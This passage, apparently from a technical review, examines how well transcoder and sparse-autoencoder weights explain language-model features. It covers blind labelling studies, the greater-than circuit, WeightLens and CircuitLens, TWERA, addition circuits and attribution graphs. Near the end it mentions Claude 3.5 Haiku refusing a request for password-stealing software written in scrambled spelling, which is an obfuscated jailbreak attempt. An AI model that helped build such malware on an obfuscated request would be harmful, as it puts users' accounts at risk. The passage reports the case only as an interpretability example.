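Seven of the nine guesses were right or mostly right. Only two of the nine were made under the ordinary rules, so at least five of the seven restricted guesses must have been right or mostly right. That is far better than chance, because a random guess about what a feature responds to would almost never be correct. The success rate is still very uncertain, since seven out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%, or about 21% to 86% if only the full successes count. The researchers also judged their own guesses,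 and may have been generous in calling some "mostly successful". A stricter test would use each guess to predict where the feature is active in fresh passages.

The unsuccessful cases show where the method is weak. In one blind study, Dunefsky and colleagues failed to identify a feature that turned out to be active in passages of economic statistics. They describe it as a local-context feature, one that depends more on the surrounding passage than on a particular word. Such a feature may draw a little from many tokens, in which case no short list of strong connections identifies it. In another study, of a feature that responds mainly to the word "caught", the path-tracing algorithm missed part of the computation. An algorithm that keeps only the strongest paths at each step can discard many weak contributions that are large in total.

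The mix of features therefore affects how hard the task is. Dunefsky and colleagues also examined 30 features of a layer-8 transcoder in the usual way, by reading the text that activates them. Five responded to a single token whatever the context, four responded to different forms of one verb, and 20 had more complicated patterns. They could not interpret the remaining one. For the first nine, finding the right word from the weights would explain most of what the feature responds to. Other features also depend on context, such as one that responds to "with" only after words that call for it, as in "filled with joy", and not in "I ate with him yesterday". A researcher who traced this feature only to the token "with" would give it a label that is wrong for much of the text containing the word.

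Golimblevskaia and colleagues used an automated method that also starts from weights. They likewise found that most of the features they could interpret with it were tied to particular tokens.

### Do the largest weights identify the largest contributions?

A label can be right even if many of the weights behind it are misleading. Feature 21046 receives more than 20,000 weights from layer 0, and the surname label is based on the two largest. On one prompt that Dunefsky and colleagues show, the main contributors were three other layer-0 features rather than the two with the largest weights.

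This need not count against the label, because a general surname feature ought to have many possible sources, and any one text will contain only a few of the surnames. A better test is whether the sources with large weights contribute a lot on average. Dunefsky and colleagues checked this for two target features by ranking the possible sources in one earlier layer, first by virtual weight and then by average attribution over a dataset. The table shows the share of sources that appear at the top of both rankings.

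| Connection | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to a layer-5 feature | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Layer 2 to a layer-8 feature | 30% | 25% | 14% |

Random lists drawn from so many features would hardly overlap, and the researchers conclude that the weights are a decent guide to the average contributions. That seems optimistic for the layer-8 feature, since seven of the ten sources with the largest weights are outside the top ten by contribution. There are only two targets, and both came up during other investigations, so we can't tell whether the difference between the rows is typical.

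The two rankings are also not independent, because a source's average attribution is its average activation times its virtual weight. If all sources had the same average activation, the rankings would match, even for a transcoder whose weights bore no relation to the original MLP. The overlap measures how much differences in activation change the ranking. It can't show that the original model uses the sources at the top of both rankings.

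The same limit applies to the blind studies. The text used to check a guess shows when the transcoder feature is active, and the transcoder computes that activation from the residual stream with its own encoder. A correct guess is evidence that features and weights fit together meaningfully. It doesn't show whether removing any one of the weights would change the model's predictions, or whether the original neurons take the same steps.

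Recent transcoder studies have tended to return to labelling features from text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* labels features by hand from the inputs that activate them most, then often intervenes on a feature to check its label. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a language model writes the descriptions from up to ten strongly activating passages per feature. One of the paper's prompts for classifying features also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes, which come from the weights, but it includes the activating passages too. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) is stricter than the blind studies because its language model receives another network's weights as text and can't run the network. But it doesn't use transcoders, so it doesn't test the weights between their features.

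### The greater-than circuit

A different way to test the method is to apply it to a behaviour that other researchers have already partly explained without transcoders. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences, for example "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and examined its predictions for the last two digits. A sensible answer is above 32. They scored the model by the probability difference:

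(total probability of years after the start year) − (total probability of all other two-digit years)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences.

To find the parts responsible, Hanna and colleagues replaced the input to one part of the model at a time with the input that part receives when the same sentence has a start year ending in "01". If the part matters, the model then starts to favour years that are too early. They found that attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLP sublayers in layers 8 to 11 do most of the comparison. Layer 10 mainly affects the output directly. Corrupting this direct contribution reduced performance by 56%, while corrupting its contribution through layer 11 reduced it by 16%.

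Most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 made almost no difference. None of the important ones can compute "greater than" alone, because that requires promoting and suppressing years in a pattern whose cutoff moves with the start year. Each neuron writes in one fixed direction, so the start year changes the strength of its pattern but not the shape. Together, the ten most important neurons approximate the correct pattern by adding up patterns of different shapes.

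A transcoder feature has the same constraint, because its decoder vector is also fixed. A transcoder can only compute greater-than by activating different combinations of features for different start years.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", for every YY from 00 to 99. They traced the layer-10 features back through attention to the start of the prompt, and the fixed weights showed that two-digit tokens were the relevant input. This result agrees with the earlier study, and finding it didn't require a separate experiment for each component. The weights also show which start years should activate each feature and which end years it promotes, so a researcher can see how the feature contributes to the comparison.

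They then kept only the k most important features in layer 10 and measured the probability difference, and did the same with the k most important neurons. When k was small, the features preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons, so they give a more compact account of this task. But the comparison favoured the transcoder, because its features were chosen from more than 20,000 and the neurons from only 3,072. The neurons might also do better under other selection rules. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and keep the strongest on each token.

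The transcoder's performance fell when the selection grew to include feature 5315. This feature ranked among the most important for the task, but it had a large effect on the predictions in the wrong direction. It may be an error of the transcoder, or it may reflect something the original MLP also does but that other neurons offset. The comparison can't distinguish these two possibilities because it measures only how well the selected units perform together.

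The comparison also removes whole features, which tests their effect on the output but not the weights leading into them. Hanna and colleagues found prompts that could help test those weights. When a sentence gives the end year first and leaves the start year to be filled in, or when the years are BC, the answer should be a smaller number, but GPT-2 small still predicts a larger one using the same circuit. An explanation based on fixed weights is supposed to hold for any text, so it should predict these mistakes in advance.

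### The same task with a cross-layer transcoder

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and returned to the greater-than task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The researchers selected influential features from an attribution graph for one prompt, with the start year 1711. They then varied the start year and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible end year, by multiplying its activation, its summed decoder vectors and the vectors for the output tokens. They also read the text that activates each feature most strongly. The table shows four of the features they discuss.

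| Feature | Start years with an effect | End years it promotes | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Mainly those above 60 | Larger years in passages full of dates |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 | Tokens before numbers under 30 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers | Tokens before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers | "and" or "or" between opposites, as in "pros and cons" |

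Goodfire found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but the features were harder to interpret as a whole than the neurons. Feature 425104 promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. Feature 349410 looks more like an entry in a lookup table than part of a general comparison, and feature 402486 promotes small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task. This may be partly because Goodfire chose the features from one prompt. Averaging over many prompts, as Hanna and colleagues did, might have removed features that matter only when the start year is 11.

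For several features, the effect on the output and the activating text suggest different labels. The most striking example is feature 399423, whose output weights on this task suggest a feature for even numbers, while its activating text suggests one for the second half of a contrasting pair. Goodfire proposes that both are instances of a general notion of opposition, with an even number as the "opposite" of an odd one. The feature may instead be about contrasting words, and its decoder vectors may overlap with the directions for even numbers because the model stores many features in few dimensions. The feature ranked sixth of 146 by its contribution to the prediction "20", so the connection does affect the output on that prompt. The weights and activating text don't show whether it also improves the model's predictions.

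## Automated descriptions from weights, tested across many features

Nine hand-studied features are too few to show how often weights reveal what a feature responds to. Golimblevskaia and colleagues automated the analysis with WeightLens, which needs no text dataset and, in its basic form, no language model to write the descriptions. They ran it on transcoders for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and scored descriptions for about 250 features per layer.

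### How WeightLens works

WeightLens builds the description of a later feature partly from the descriptions of earlier ones. For each feature it takes four steps:

1. Take the feature's de-embedding scores and keep only the extreme outliers. The cutoff is a z-score (the number of standard deviations above the mean) of 4 to 4.5.
2. Score the tokens the feature promotes, using its decoder vector, and keep the outliers in the same way.
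3. Find earlier features whose virtual weights to this one have a z-score above 3, and add their tokens to the candidates from step 1.
4. Run the model on each candidate token by itself, and discard the candidates that don't activate the feature.

The method assumes that a connection far stronger than the rest will hold in most contexts. It also assumes that a list of tokens can describe what the feature responds to, and that each token will activate the feature with no text around it. The second assumption fails for many features, such as the one in GPT-2 small that responds to "with" only after words that call for it.

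The first assumption is risky because there are so many candidate weights. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 8 of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would exceed a z-score of 4 by chance, and about one would exceed 4.5. The cutoff for connections between features is only 3, so in a transcoder with 16,384 features per layer, about 22 features in each earlier layer would pass it by chance.

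A layer-20 feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "all" shows why the third step is useful. The tokens with the highest direct scores for this feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it. But the feature also has a very strong virtual weight from a layer-18 feature whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", so WeightLens can find the right word through the layer-18 feature. On the prompt "The team completed all", the embedding of "all" adds 8.91 to the layer-20 feature's input and the layer-18 feature adds 8.03.

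Other strong connections don't help explain a feature. One layer-21 feature responds to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest connections comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Without the fourth step, the FAQ tokens would enter the description and could then carry over into the descriptions of features in later layers.

The fourth step takes little compute because each test is one token long. But it measures activations, and it would be unnecessary if outlier weights were reliable by themselves. It can also discard a connection that may be real. For example, one layer-3 feature responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and it has a strong connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer-3 feature on its own, so WeightLens drops both. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature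 and often appears in its strongest examples. The resulting description is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the plotting code.

### Four scores for a description

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the descriptions with four measures from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025). *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same measures for descriptions written in a structured language. All four measures rely on a second language model to write or judge text.

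**Clarity** measures whether someone could use the description to produce text that activates the feature. The language model writes passages that fit the description, and the score compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text:

clarity = |2p − 1|

Here p is the share of pairs in which the written passage activates the feature more than the ordinary passage does. If p is 0.5, the description is no help and the score is 0. If p is 0.9, the score is 0.8.

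**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on ordinary text only. The judge rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how well it fits the description. The calculation drops the passages rated 1 and compares activations on those rated 0 with activations on those rated 2.

**Purity** measures whether the feature is also active on text that doesn't fit the description. The rated passages are ranked by activation. For each passage that fits, the metric takes the share of fitting passages among those ranked at least as high. Purity is the average of these shares. A description that covers only one of a feature's two meanings can have high clarity and low purity.

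**Faithfulness** concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes. The experimenters multiply the feature's activation by several factors, from −50 to 50 in the original tests, let the model continue a text, and ask the judge how often the described concept appears:

faithfulness = max(R_max − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0)

R_0 is the share of continuations containing the concept when the feature is off, and R_max is the highest share for any factor. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature off and in 28% at the best factor, the score is 0.2. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is unsuited to features that suppress a concept.

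The judge is another source of error. Puri and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o mini as the judge and compared its ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two models agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0, 79% of those it rated 2, and only 45% of those it rated 1, which is why the calculation drops passages rated 1. A judge may also have biases that agreement between two related models won't reveal. For instance, Puri and colleagues suggest that the judge might mention a concept's language only when it isn't English.

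### How the descriptions scored

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with two methods that describe a feature using text that activates it. The first produced the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions for many public dictionaries. The second, MaxAct* from the FADE paper, gives a language model 15 passages drawn from the 1,000 that activate the feature most. The table shows scores for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over the ten layers tested. For the second row, a language model summarised the tokens that WeightLens found and those the feature promotes.

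| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with promoted tokens and summary | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens has a clear lead in clarity and a small one in responsiveness, though it trails MaxAct* in responsiveness in each of the four layers tested up to layer 10. It does considerably worse than both alternatives in purity. One would expect this pattern from descriptions that are precise but incomplete, since a list of tokens leaves out whatever else activates the feature.

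WeightLens's lead in clarity overstates its advantage, because the clarity test partly repeats the method's own final check. A token enters a WeightLens description only if it activates the feature. The clarity test then has a language model write text from the description, and that text will often contain the same tokens. MaxAct* descriptions are not filtered this way, so a fairer comparison would apply the same kind of filter to both.

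Faithfulness is close to zero for every method, so we can't use it to judge which descriptions are better. In layer 21, WeightLens and both alternatives score 0.02. Puri and colleagues had found about 0.17 for SAE features in layer 20 of the same model and about 0.01 for its neurons, so transcoder features score more like neurons than like SAE features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest this is because an SAE feature represents part of the whole residual stream, whereas a transcoder feature represents part of what one MLP sublayer adds, and other layers may supply the same information. They propose changing groups of features or whole circuits instead of one feature at a time.

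### The features that weights don't describe

WeightLens gives no description when no candidate token activates the feature. It produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the two newer models, the weights and the token check therefore leave at least two thirds of the features without a validated description.

This also affects the comparison in the table, which seems to rest mainly on features for which WeightLens worked. In layer 12 of Gemma, MaxAct* has a clarity of 0.33 in that comparison but 0.17 in a separate test by the same researchers. The table's features were evidently easier to describe.

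The share of validated descriptions drops in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, and partly recovers later. In Gemma, it is lowest in layer 12, even though only about six of that layer's features are active per token. Most of the layer's features respond to specific patterns that depend on context. By layer 21, more features respond to a particular token and promote its usual continuation, such as "for" after "apologize".

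GPT-2 small shows no such drop. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect the cause is rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 doesn't. These rotate the vectors that attention heads compare by an angle that depends on position. This is a guess, and rotary embeddings affect where heads attend, which direct weights between features leave out in every model. The difference could also come from the transcoders, which come from different groups and differ in sparsity. Even within the Gemma set, the number of active features per token falls from 70–88 in the first eight layers to 13–41 in the last eight.

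Features that are described poorly from their weights also tend to be described poorly from the text that activates them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested this with the Neuronpedia descriptions, and the result fits their view that most interpretable features are tied to tokens. If they are right, descriptions from weights miss less than the percentages suggest, because many of the remaining features have no simple description. Alternatively, both methods may miss patterns that a better method would find. In their published prompt for MaxAct*, for example, Puri and colleagues tell the language model to ignore the broader context unless it is absolutely necessary, which makes the prompt poorly suited to describing features that depend on context.

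### Adding context with CircuitLens

CircuitLens, a companion method from the same researchers, describes the features that depend on context. It starts from real passages and uses attribution to find the earlier tokens that contributed to the feature through attention heads. It hides the rest of each passage and groups the passages by which earlier features contributed. A language model then describes each group, and the method merges the descriptions. CircuitLens can also generate up to 15 more tokens and record which ones the feature helped to produce.

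One feature in layer 12 is active on names and nouns with no obvious common theme. After CircuitLens hides the irrelevant tokens, the remaining context consists of words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The feature responds to things the text marks as definite or already mentioned. A feature in layer 21 is active on "on" and certain verbs, and the generated text shows that it promotes phrases such as "the basis of".

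With the same 2.3 billion tokens of text, CircuitLens had an average clarity of 0.62, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct*, and about equal purity. So some features that look uninterpretable from their strongest examples do have a pattern a person can follow. Layer 12 remained hard, with a clarity of only 0.27.

CircuitLens did worse with a smaller dataset of 24 million tokens, where its clarity averaged 0.43. Adding the tokens from WeightLens raised this to 0.51, so the weights contributed information that the smaller dataset had not supplied. But CircuitLens recalculates its attributions on every passage, so its successes are not evidence that the fixed weights are enough on their own.

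### A weight-based account of SAE features

Liu and Deng (2026) use weights differently in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a study of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They multiplied each feature's vectors by matrices from the language model, without running any text, to make four kinds of prediction.

| Feature vector | Multiplied by | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
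| Encoder | Token embeddings | Tokens that activate the feature |
| Decoder | Unembedding matrix | Next tokens that the feature promotes |
| Decoder | Query matrices of the next layer | What a position with this feature attends to |
| Decoder | Key matrices of the next layer | What attends to a position with this feature |

The last two combine into a fixed score for each pair of features in each attention head:

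score(i, j) = (d_i W_Q) · (d_j W_K) / √n

Here d_i and d_j are decoder vectors, W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and n is the dimension of its queries and keys. The score measures how strongly the head would attend from a position with feature i to a position with feature j. Virtual weights between transcoder features leave out this information about where attention goes.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the top tokens from one of the first two calculations have similar spellings and embeddings, and if a few tokens dominate the scores. By the decoder calculation, about a quarter of the Gemma features and 21% of the Llama features qualify. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. For Gemma 2 9B, the share ranges from 50.5% with lenient cutoffs to 10.0% with strict ones, though the pattern across layers barely changes.

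Liu and Deng also define two roles in attention. When attention is divided among all the features in the dictionary, a query specialist gives over 95% of its attention to ten of them in at least one head. A key hub receives, on average, over 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. To test these categories, they turned off one feature at a time at a position where it was active and measured the effect the weights predicted. For comparison, they turned off another feature that was active at the same position, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and was not in the category. The table gives the range of medians across layers and, in the last column, how often the feature in the category had the larger effect.

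| Selected feature | Effect measured | Selected | Comparison | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Change in the score of its top token | 0.8–7.1 | 0.02–0.12 | 88–100% |
| Query specialist | KL divergence of the attention pattern | 0.010–0.246 | 0.00004–0.0017 | 93–100% |
| Key hub | Change in attention from later positions | 0.0001–0.0029 | 0.00001–0.0002 | 88–98% |

The effects are consistent, but the comparison exaggerates how special the selected features are. Turning a feature off removes its activation times its decoder vector. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations. They tested each selected feature on the prompt that activates it most, while the comparison feature only had to be active on that prompt. Some of the difference in effect may therefore come from a difference in activation.

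The result for semantic features is also less surprising near the end of the model. A feature in layer 40 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B writes almost directly to the output, so removing it is bound to lower the score of the token it promotes. The change of about 1.4 for features in layer 5 is more informative, because most of the model lies between those features and the output.

The mix of feature categories changes with depth. In Gemma, semantic features are common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, whereas Llama uses separate matrices. In Llama, features with coherent input tokens cluster in the early layers and those with coherent output tokens in the late layers. Each group makes up less than 3% of features near layer 13. Participation in attention peaks around the middle layers, most clearly in Gemma. Features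 that promote a clear set of output tokens tend to participate less than others, while Llama's early features with clear input tokens participate more.

This agrees with the drop WeightLens shows in the middle layers and could explain it. If many of those features work by directing attention or combining context, their vectors needn't align with any token. The agreement is useful because the two studies used different dictionaries and criteria.

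The SAE results carry over to transcoders only in part. The decoder calculations apply to any vector written to the residual stream, so the same formulas work for transcoder features. But the measured effects may be quite different, as the low faithfulness scores for transcoder features suggest. An SAE's encoder and decoder work on the same vector, and in Gemma 2 9B their average cosine similarity is about 0.8, whereas a transcoder's encoder and decoder are on opposite sides of an MLP sublayer, so what a feature reads can be a poor guide to what it writes.

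Liu and Deng note that turning off a feature also tests only its decoder. It shows what the feature does once active, but not whether the encoder calculation picked out the right inputs. For the encoder, they rely on a language model's judgment of whether the top tokens form a coherent group. A virtual weight between transcoder features combines the decoder of one feature with the encoder of another, so both sides need to be right.

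### From labels back to connections

The scores for WeightLens measure the quality of its feature descriptions, and a good description can come from mostly misleading connections. If ten outlier weights suggest ten tokens for a feature and only one of them activates it, WeightLens discards the other nine and may still produce an excellent description. The share of suggested tokens that activate the feature would be a better measure of how far to trust the weights.

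The scores also don't show how much the weights contribute to the descriptions, because every version of WeightLens in the comparison includes the token check. Running the model once on a single token gives the activation of every transcoder feature, so about 256,000 runs, one for each token in Gemma's vocabulary, would find every token that activates a feature by itself, without any analysis of the weights. Using the weights would still save computation and might suggest why a token activates a feature.

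The most direct evidence about connections comes from the layer-20 feature for "all". Two of its strongest virtual weights, from features in layers 16 and 18, also appear as strong connections in the attribution graph for "The team completed all". Golimblevskaia and colleagues present this as support for their assumption that outlier connections hold across contexts, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee it for other texts containing the word. The support is very weak, because the assumption covers millions of weights and this example tests one feature on one prompt.

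A test of the weights themselves would have to test connections individually, much as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) predicts when each parameter is active. Liu and Deng's interventions don't do this either. Turning off a feature cuts all its outgoing connections at once, so the effect could be large even if most of those connections were spurious.

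## Large models: weighting connections by how often features are active together

How often two features are active together gives some information about the connection between them, without any intervention. If two features are never active on the same token, the weight between them probably has no effect, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues applied this idea to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

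As before, the virtual weight between two CLT features is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors that the target can read. This weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream.

### Large weights that nothing uses

In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined the raw weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest connections led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

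They then sampled 1,000 features, equally across layers, from those active on addition prompts that appeared in attribution graphs. They computed every weight into and out of these features and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Most weights were small, and in many of the smallest size ranges fewer than 10% of the pairs were ever active together. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion went unused. A later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that many weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku also go unused over millions of tokens.

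In such a sparse dictionary, most pairs of unrelated features will never be active together. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and about 88 active per token, so the average feature is active on one token in about 114,000. Two independent features with that rate would be active together about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens. The unused small weights are therefore unsurprising, but the unused large ones are better evidence of interference, because a strong positive connection that the model relies on should produce some joint activity. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the text sample may have missed the rare passages where a connection matters.

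### Two formulas for weighting by activity

Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies each weight by the average activation of its source, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

ERA_ij = E[1(a_j > 0) × a_i] × V_ij

Here i is the source, j is the target, a is a feature's activation and V_ij is the virtual weight. The term 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all tokens in the dataset. The result is the source's average direct contribution to an active target.

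Weak activations often occur on inputs unrelated to a feature's main meaning. The target-weighted version, TWERA, therefore gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA_ij = (E[a_j × a_i] / E[a_j]) × V_ij

Suppose a target is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 1 on eight of them and 16 on the other two. Four sources connect to it, each of which has an activation of 5 when active.

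| Source | Where the source is active | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 tokens where other inputs keep the target off | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | The 8 tokens where the target is weakly active | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| C | The 2 tokens where the target is strongly active | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| D | 50 tokens where the source itself keeps the target off | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

For source C, the average of a_j × a_i is 2 × 16 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.16. The target's average activation is (8 × 1 + 2 × 16) / 1,000 = 0.04. Dividing 0.16 by 0.04 and multiplying by the weight of 0.1 gives a TWERA of 0.4. The same calculation for source B gives 0.2. B has twice the raw weight of C, but C has the higher TWERA because it is active when the target responds most strongly.

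Unlike raw weights, ERA and TWERA don't depend on how a source's scale is split between its decoder vector and its activations, so sources with different scales can be compared.

### What the weighted connections show

Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA produced a list with many more interpretable connections. Another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee, both of which had large raw weights, stayed on the list, while many unrelated features dropped off.

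In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used TWERA to trace connections to and from a Claude 3.5 Haiku feature for harmful requests in general. Its inputs included features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer security, and its outputs led to features for refusing. They also made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and had strong TWERA connections to one another. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general feature for harmful requests.

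These results depend more on joint activity than they appear to. Features that are active on the same tokens tend to concern the same subject, so a list sorted by joint activity alone would also look sensible. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values, so the activity statistics do much more than filter out a few spurious connections. Shuffling the weights among pairs and sorting again would show how much the weights themselves contribute. The agreement with the 200 graphs is also less independent than it appears, because the graphs use the same features, vectors and activations.

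The scores also depend on the dataset. The features for harmful requests are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant, so their connections would score close to zero on a dataset of novels. Although accurate for novels, those scores would understate how much the model uses these connections in conversations.

A more basic problem is that TWERA handles inhibition poorly. Source D in the table has the largest weight and completely suppresses the target, but it scores zero, the same as the irrelevant source A. If a source only weakens the target, the connection keeps a negative score, but TWERA gives less weight to tokens where the source is active because the target is less active on them.

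Lindsey and colleagues studied the inhibitory circuit mentioned earlier, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with the same question about the invented name Michael Batkin. They focused on features that were active for at least one name. The features for being unable to answer were active for Batkin but inactive or weaker for Jordan. In Jordan's case, features for known people and known answers inhibited them. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. This method works when a researcher already suspects which contrast matters, but it isn't a way to search millions of features.

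Even a perfect record of joint activity would show only which connections occur on data, not which ones improve the model's predictions. For example, features for Texas and cattle might often be active together and have a weight of 0.1 between them only because their directions overlap. TWERA could rank this connection highly even if the connection made the model's predictions slightly worse. Fisher effectiveness, which serves the same purpose as TWERA, measures a weight's effect on the output distribution, but a weight with a large effect can also make predictions worse.

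### Addition

Researchers can restrict the analysis to features that are active in a narrow domain, instead of weighting connections by how often features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues ran the models on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least 10 of them. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. They plotted each feature's activation for every pair of numbers, which completely describes when the feature is active on these prompts.

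With this restriction, most of the raw virtual weights made sense. Some features respond to one of the two numbers, for example a second number ending in 9. They connect to "lookup-table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These, in turn, connect to features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. A parallel set of features estimates the size of the sum.

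The lookup-table step is necessary for a mathematical reason. When the two numbers contribute separately to a feature, its input before the threshold has the form

input(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant

It follows that

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, at least one term on the right must also exceed the threshold, so the feature is active on 1+3 or 2+4 as well. The model therefore can't detect the sum in one step. The same constraint applies to the original neurons, which makes an intermediate step plausible in the original model too.

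Interventions on "36+59" gave mixed support for the details. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku output 98 instead of 95, as if both final digits were 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, but the model output 91.

A fixed weight should also hold outside the domain where researchers found it. The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations when the next number should end in 5. In one citation, the model must predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the path from the feature to the final digit works in more than one kind of text.

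However, an active connection can promote a wrong answer. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 promote the answer 9, although the model correctly predicts 27. The same features also supply the intermediate result needed to compute 27, so whether a connection helps depends on the prompt.

It is also unclear whether the original model adds in this way. A joint report by several research groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath in August 2025, points to evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs show lookup tables instead. Transcoders are trained to produce accurate outputs but not to preserve the geometry of the model's representations, so a transcoder could split a smooth structure into many separate cases. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as largely compatible, with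 the features giving coarse and precise versions of the same method.

### Attribution graphs

Outside narrow domains like addition, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections difficult to understand. For most of their work they used attribution graphs, which describe the model's computation on one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the likely next tokens. To calculate the connections, they hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they have on that prompt. Apart from a constant, the input to each target feature t is then an exact sum:

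input to t = Σ_s a_s × w_st

The weight w_st includes routes through attention heads as well as the direct route.

This removes most interference, because only about a hundred features are active per token and a spurious weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing. Spurious weights between two active features remain. The results are also less general, because w_st changes whenever attention or normalisation changes. The joint report calls the graphs "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model computes 57+39 but not how it adds numbers in general.

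Even one short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each connection's weight, scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply these shares along every path to the output. A node's influence is the sum of these products over all its paths. Keeping only the most influential parts typically removes about 90% of the nodes and cuts the number of connections by a factor of 500, but loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

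Errors limit how much a graph can explain in the first place. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure this. Completeness is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

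| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of transcoder explain almost the same share of each step, so the large gap in replacement score probably comes from the number of steps. In the graphs for a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If the paths for the "telephone" prompt have similar lengths and every step keeps the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores should be roughly 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, which are close to the actual scores. The CLT's higher score is an advantage only if its shorter paths match the original computation, and CLTs can take shortcuts that the model doesn't.

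On unusual text, errors can hide the whole computation. One prompt, written in scrambled spelling, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features.

### Testing the graphs in the original model

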